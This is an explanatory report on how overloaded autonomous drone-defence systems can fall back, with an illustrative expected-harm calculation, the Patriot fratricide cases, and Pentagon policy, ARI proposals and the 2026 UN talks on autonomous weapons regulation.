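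A system pushed past its operating limits can stop, hand decisions to a person, handle only the most urgent objects, or continue with reduced function. Suppose 200 drones approach a defended site between a town and the sea, 80 of them over the sea. The system normally tracks 96% of drones correctly, but only 58% when it tries to follow all 200. It has a 70% chance of stopping each drone it tracks correctly and engages, and there are enough interceptors for all of them. An operator has two minutes to approve shots, and each approval takes five seconds.

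| Response to overload | Drones stopped on average | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop firing | 0 | All 200 drones get through |
| Ask the operator to approve each shot | 17 | Time runs out after 24 decisions |
| Engage only the 90 most urgent | 60 | The system may choose the wrong 90 |
| Engage only over the sea | 54 | Nothing stops the 120 drones over the town |
| Carry on as normal | 81 | The system may fire at the wrong objects more often |

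Carrying on as normal stops the most drones, but it is also the only choice in the table that lets the system operate without restrictions outside the conditions it was tested in. The tests showed how many drones the system would track correctly but not how often it would fire at an airliner in the same sky, so intercepting more drones does not necessarily mean less harm.

Handing decisions to a person works best when there are few of them and the person already knows what is happening. An overload usually produces many decisions at once, and the person may have been watching a system that rarely needed help. The figure of 17 also depends on the operator approving only correct tracks.

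To pick the most urgent objects, the system has to estimate when each one will arrive. A drone 4 km away flying at 150 metres per second arrives in 27 seconds, while one 2 km away flying at 50 metres per second takes 40 seconds, so a rule that chose the nearest objects would put them in the wrong order. But the estimates rely on speed and direction from the tracks, which may be failing.

Falling back to fewer functions suits systems that do several jobs. A station camera that can no longer follow individuals may still be able to alert staff that a platform is very full. If it cannot do even that, it should report the failure, because staff could take the lack of an alert to mean that the platform is empty.

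Operators can also make mistakes when they leave a fallback. After a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, the US Army kept launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Ten days later, a tactical director ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them. According to ARI, which cites Hawley's study of Patriot, the change automatically triggered the engagement that destroyed the American F/A-18. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

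### When holding fire is the greater danger

Stopping is a safe fallback for a machine that can do harm only by acting. If an armed drone above a market cannot tell fighters from shoppers, holding fire protects the crowd. But a missile defence that holds fire leaves people at the site exposed to the attack it was built to stop, and it reaches this fallback when there are too many objects for it to handle, which is when people most need the defence. An attacker who learned that a defence stops above a certain number of objects would have a reason to exceed that number.

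The right choice depends on which error does more harm. Let p be the probability that an object is hostile, a the harm from firing at a harmless object and b the harm from letting a hostile one through. If a shot always stops its target, firing causes less expected harm than holding fire when:

p × b > (1 − p) × a, or p > a/(a + b)

The harms in this table are invented and show only how the result changes:

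| Situation | Harm from a wrong shot (a) | Harm from a miss (b) | Firing does less harm if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship in closed waters, where the object may be a bird | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Air base, where it may be a returning jet | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Armed drone above a crowded market | 95 | 5 | 95% |

Suppose the software's label "hostile" is right 97% of the time inside the envelope but only 70% of the time in an overload. By this rule, the ship and the air base should still fire, but the drone above the market should hold fire. The same overload can therefore justify different fallbacks, even for systems with identical software. If shots stop their targets only 70% of the time, b falls to 35 for the air base and the threshold rises to 59%.

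The rule is hardest to use where both errors could kill many people, such as at an air base where friendly jets are returning during a missile attack. A small error in p can then change the answer, and nobody has measured p outside the envelope. Commanders can reduce the harm from one error in advance, without making the other more likely, by closing the airspace, giving friendly aircraft a separate route or moving people into shelters.

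Commanders must also consider their legal duties, not only the calculations, when making the decision. International humanitarian law requires them to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

### What the Pentagon requires

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt. A weapon must also complete each engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander intends. If it cannot, its fallback must be to end the engagement or ask the operator before continuing. The directive's policy section gives no maximum number of objects, minimum spacing or acceptable error rate.

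Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures fall outside what the officials approved. An increase from 5 expected drones to 200 could arguably count as a new environment, but the directive does not mention numbers. It also requires the services to monitor weapons for changes that call for more testing.

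Weapons that defend crewed ships or staffed bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks" do not need this senior review if an operator supervises them and they target objects instead of people. This rule can exempt the systems most likely to face many objects at once. The drone defence in the example would qualify, but it would still have to meet the testing requirements.

The policy is also limited to the Defense Department and does not cover the CIA, police or border agencies, according to *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic.

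The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The update was due by 3 September, but whether the department has issued it is unconfirmed.

Other Pentagon documents show pressure to give machines more autonomy. Targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine says the speed of future warfare may require complete autonomy, but it also warns of serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike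 targets by itself and that a human is always involved in critical decisions.

According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a September 2026 memo on counter-drone equipment requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay in approving a system alongside the risk of using it. Officials are to grant interim or time-limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This could get useful defences to exposed bases sooner. But if the earlier tests used only a few drones, the approval could carry over to a base where hundreds are expected, unless someone treats the larger number as a material change. The memo leaves the rules for operating the equipment unchanged. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later issued a corrected copy, according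 to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

Monitoring after deployment is uneven. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use, although Pentagon guidelines encourage this. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. The survey also covered programme oversight, so it does not show whether the software can detect an overload.

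### Certification before purchase

ARI wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract for an AI system. The supplier would have to provide a model card, a standard document that lists the system's training data and the gaps in it, the conditions in which tests have validated the system, its known failures and its unsuitable uses. For the drone defence, the card would include the limit of 90 objects and rule out sites where larger attacks are likely.

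The argument for certifying so early is that design choices are hard to reverse. By the time a system reaches its users, its developers have already chosen the training data and decided which failures to study. A card would also give commanders and Congress the same information. But it would not help the system detect when it was outside its operating limits. Many suppliers also could not test against 200 real drones before winning a contract, since realistic threats are hard to stage even at government ranges. Certificates for large attacks would probably rely mostly on simulation.

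ARI also proposes giving a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. It says people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and gain little after about seven. One of the two studies it cites for these figures tested drivers of automated cars, so the figures may not apply to a weapons crew. ARI argues that an operator cannot properly assess and override a recommendation when an engagement lasts 10 seconds or less. It therefore presents five seconds as a bare minimum that would also require training and well-designed displays.

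The rule is weaker still when many objects appear at once. If one operator spends five seconds on each object in turn, 50 objects take more than four minutes. If the same five seconds cover all 50, the operator has a tenth of a second for each. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to time-critical defences. Like the exception to the directive's senior review, this exception covers the systems most likely to face a saturation attack.

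### The Red Cross proposals and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes international limits, similar to an operating envelope, on the types of target that autonomous weapons may attack and on the area, duration and scale of their use. Anews describes how the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, and the limits respond to that uncertainty.

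The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people and those whose effects are unpredictable, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A defence that fires only at drones would not directly target people, so it would face restrictions instead of a ban if its effects were predictable. Test results could help define "unpredictable", because engineers have little basis for predicting how a learned detector will behave in scenes much more crowded than any they have tested.

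Countries have discussed rules for these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. At the treaty's seventh review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, the members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted finished by the end of 2026.

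About 100 countries supported binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* lists seven that formally proposed negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Ukraine, which uses autonomous functions in its defence, was among the countries that supported or were willing to accept a protocol, according to LB.ua. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

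Supporters argue that delay puts civilians at risk. Brazil's ambassador said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. The UN human rights office warned that, without a ban, armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain autonomous weapons that target people.

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a commitment to binding rules. In earlier rounds, American and Russian diplomats argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. That law already applies to autonomous weapons, but it contains no specific limits on their area, duration or scale. Russia's procedural objections also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

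The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others support. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the two-year mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots said the mandate set out no clear path to a binding agreement.
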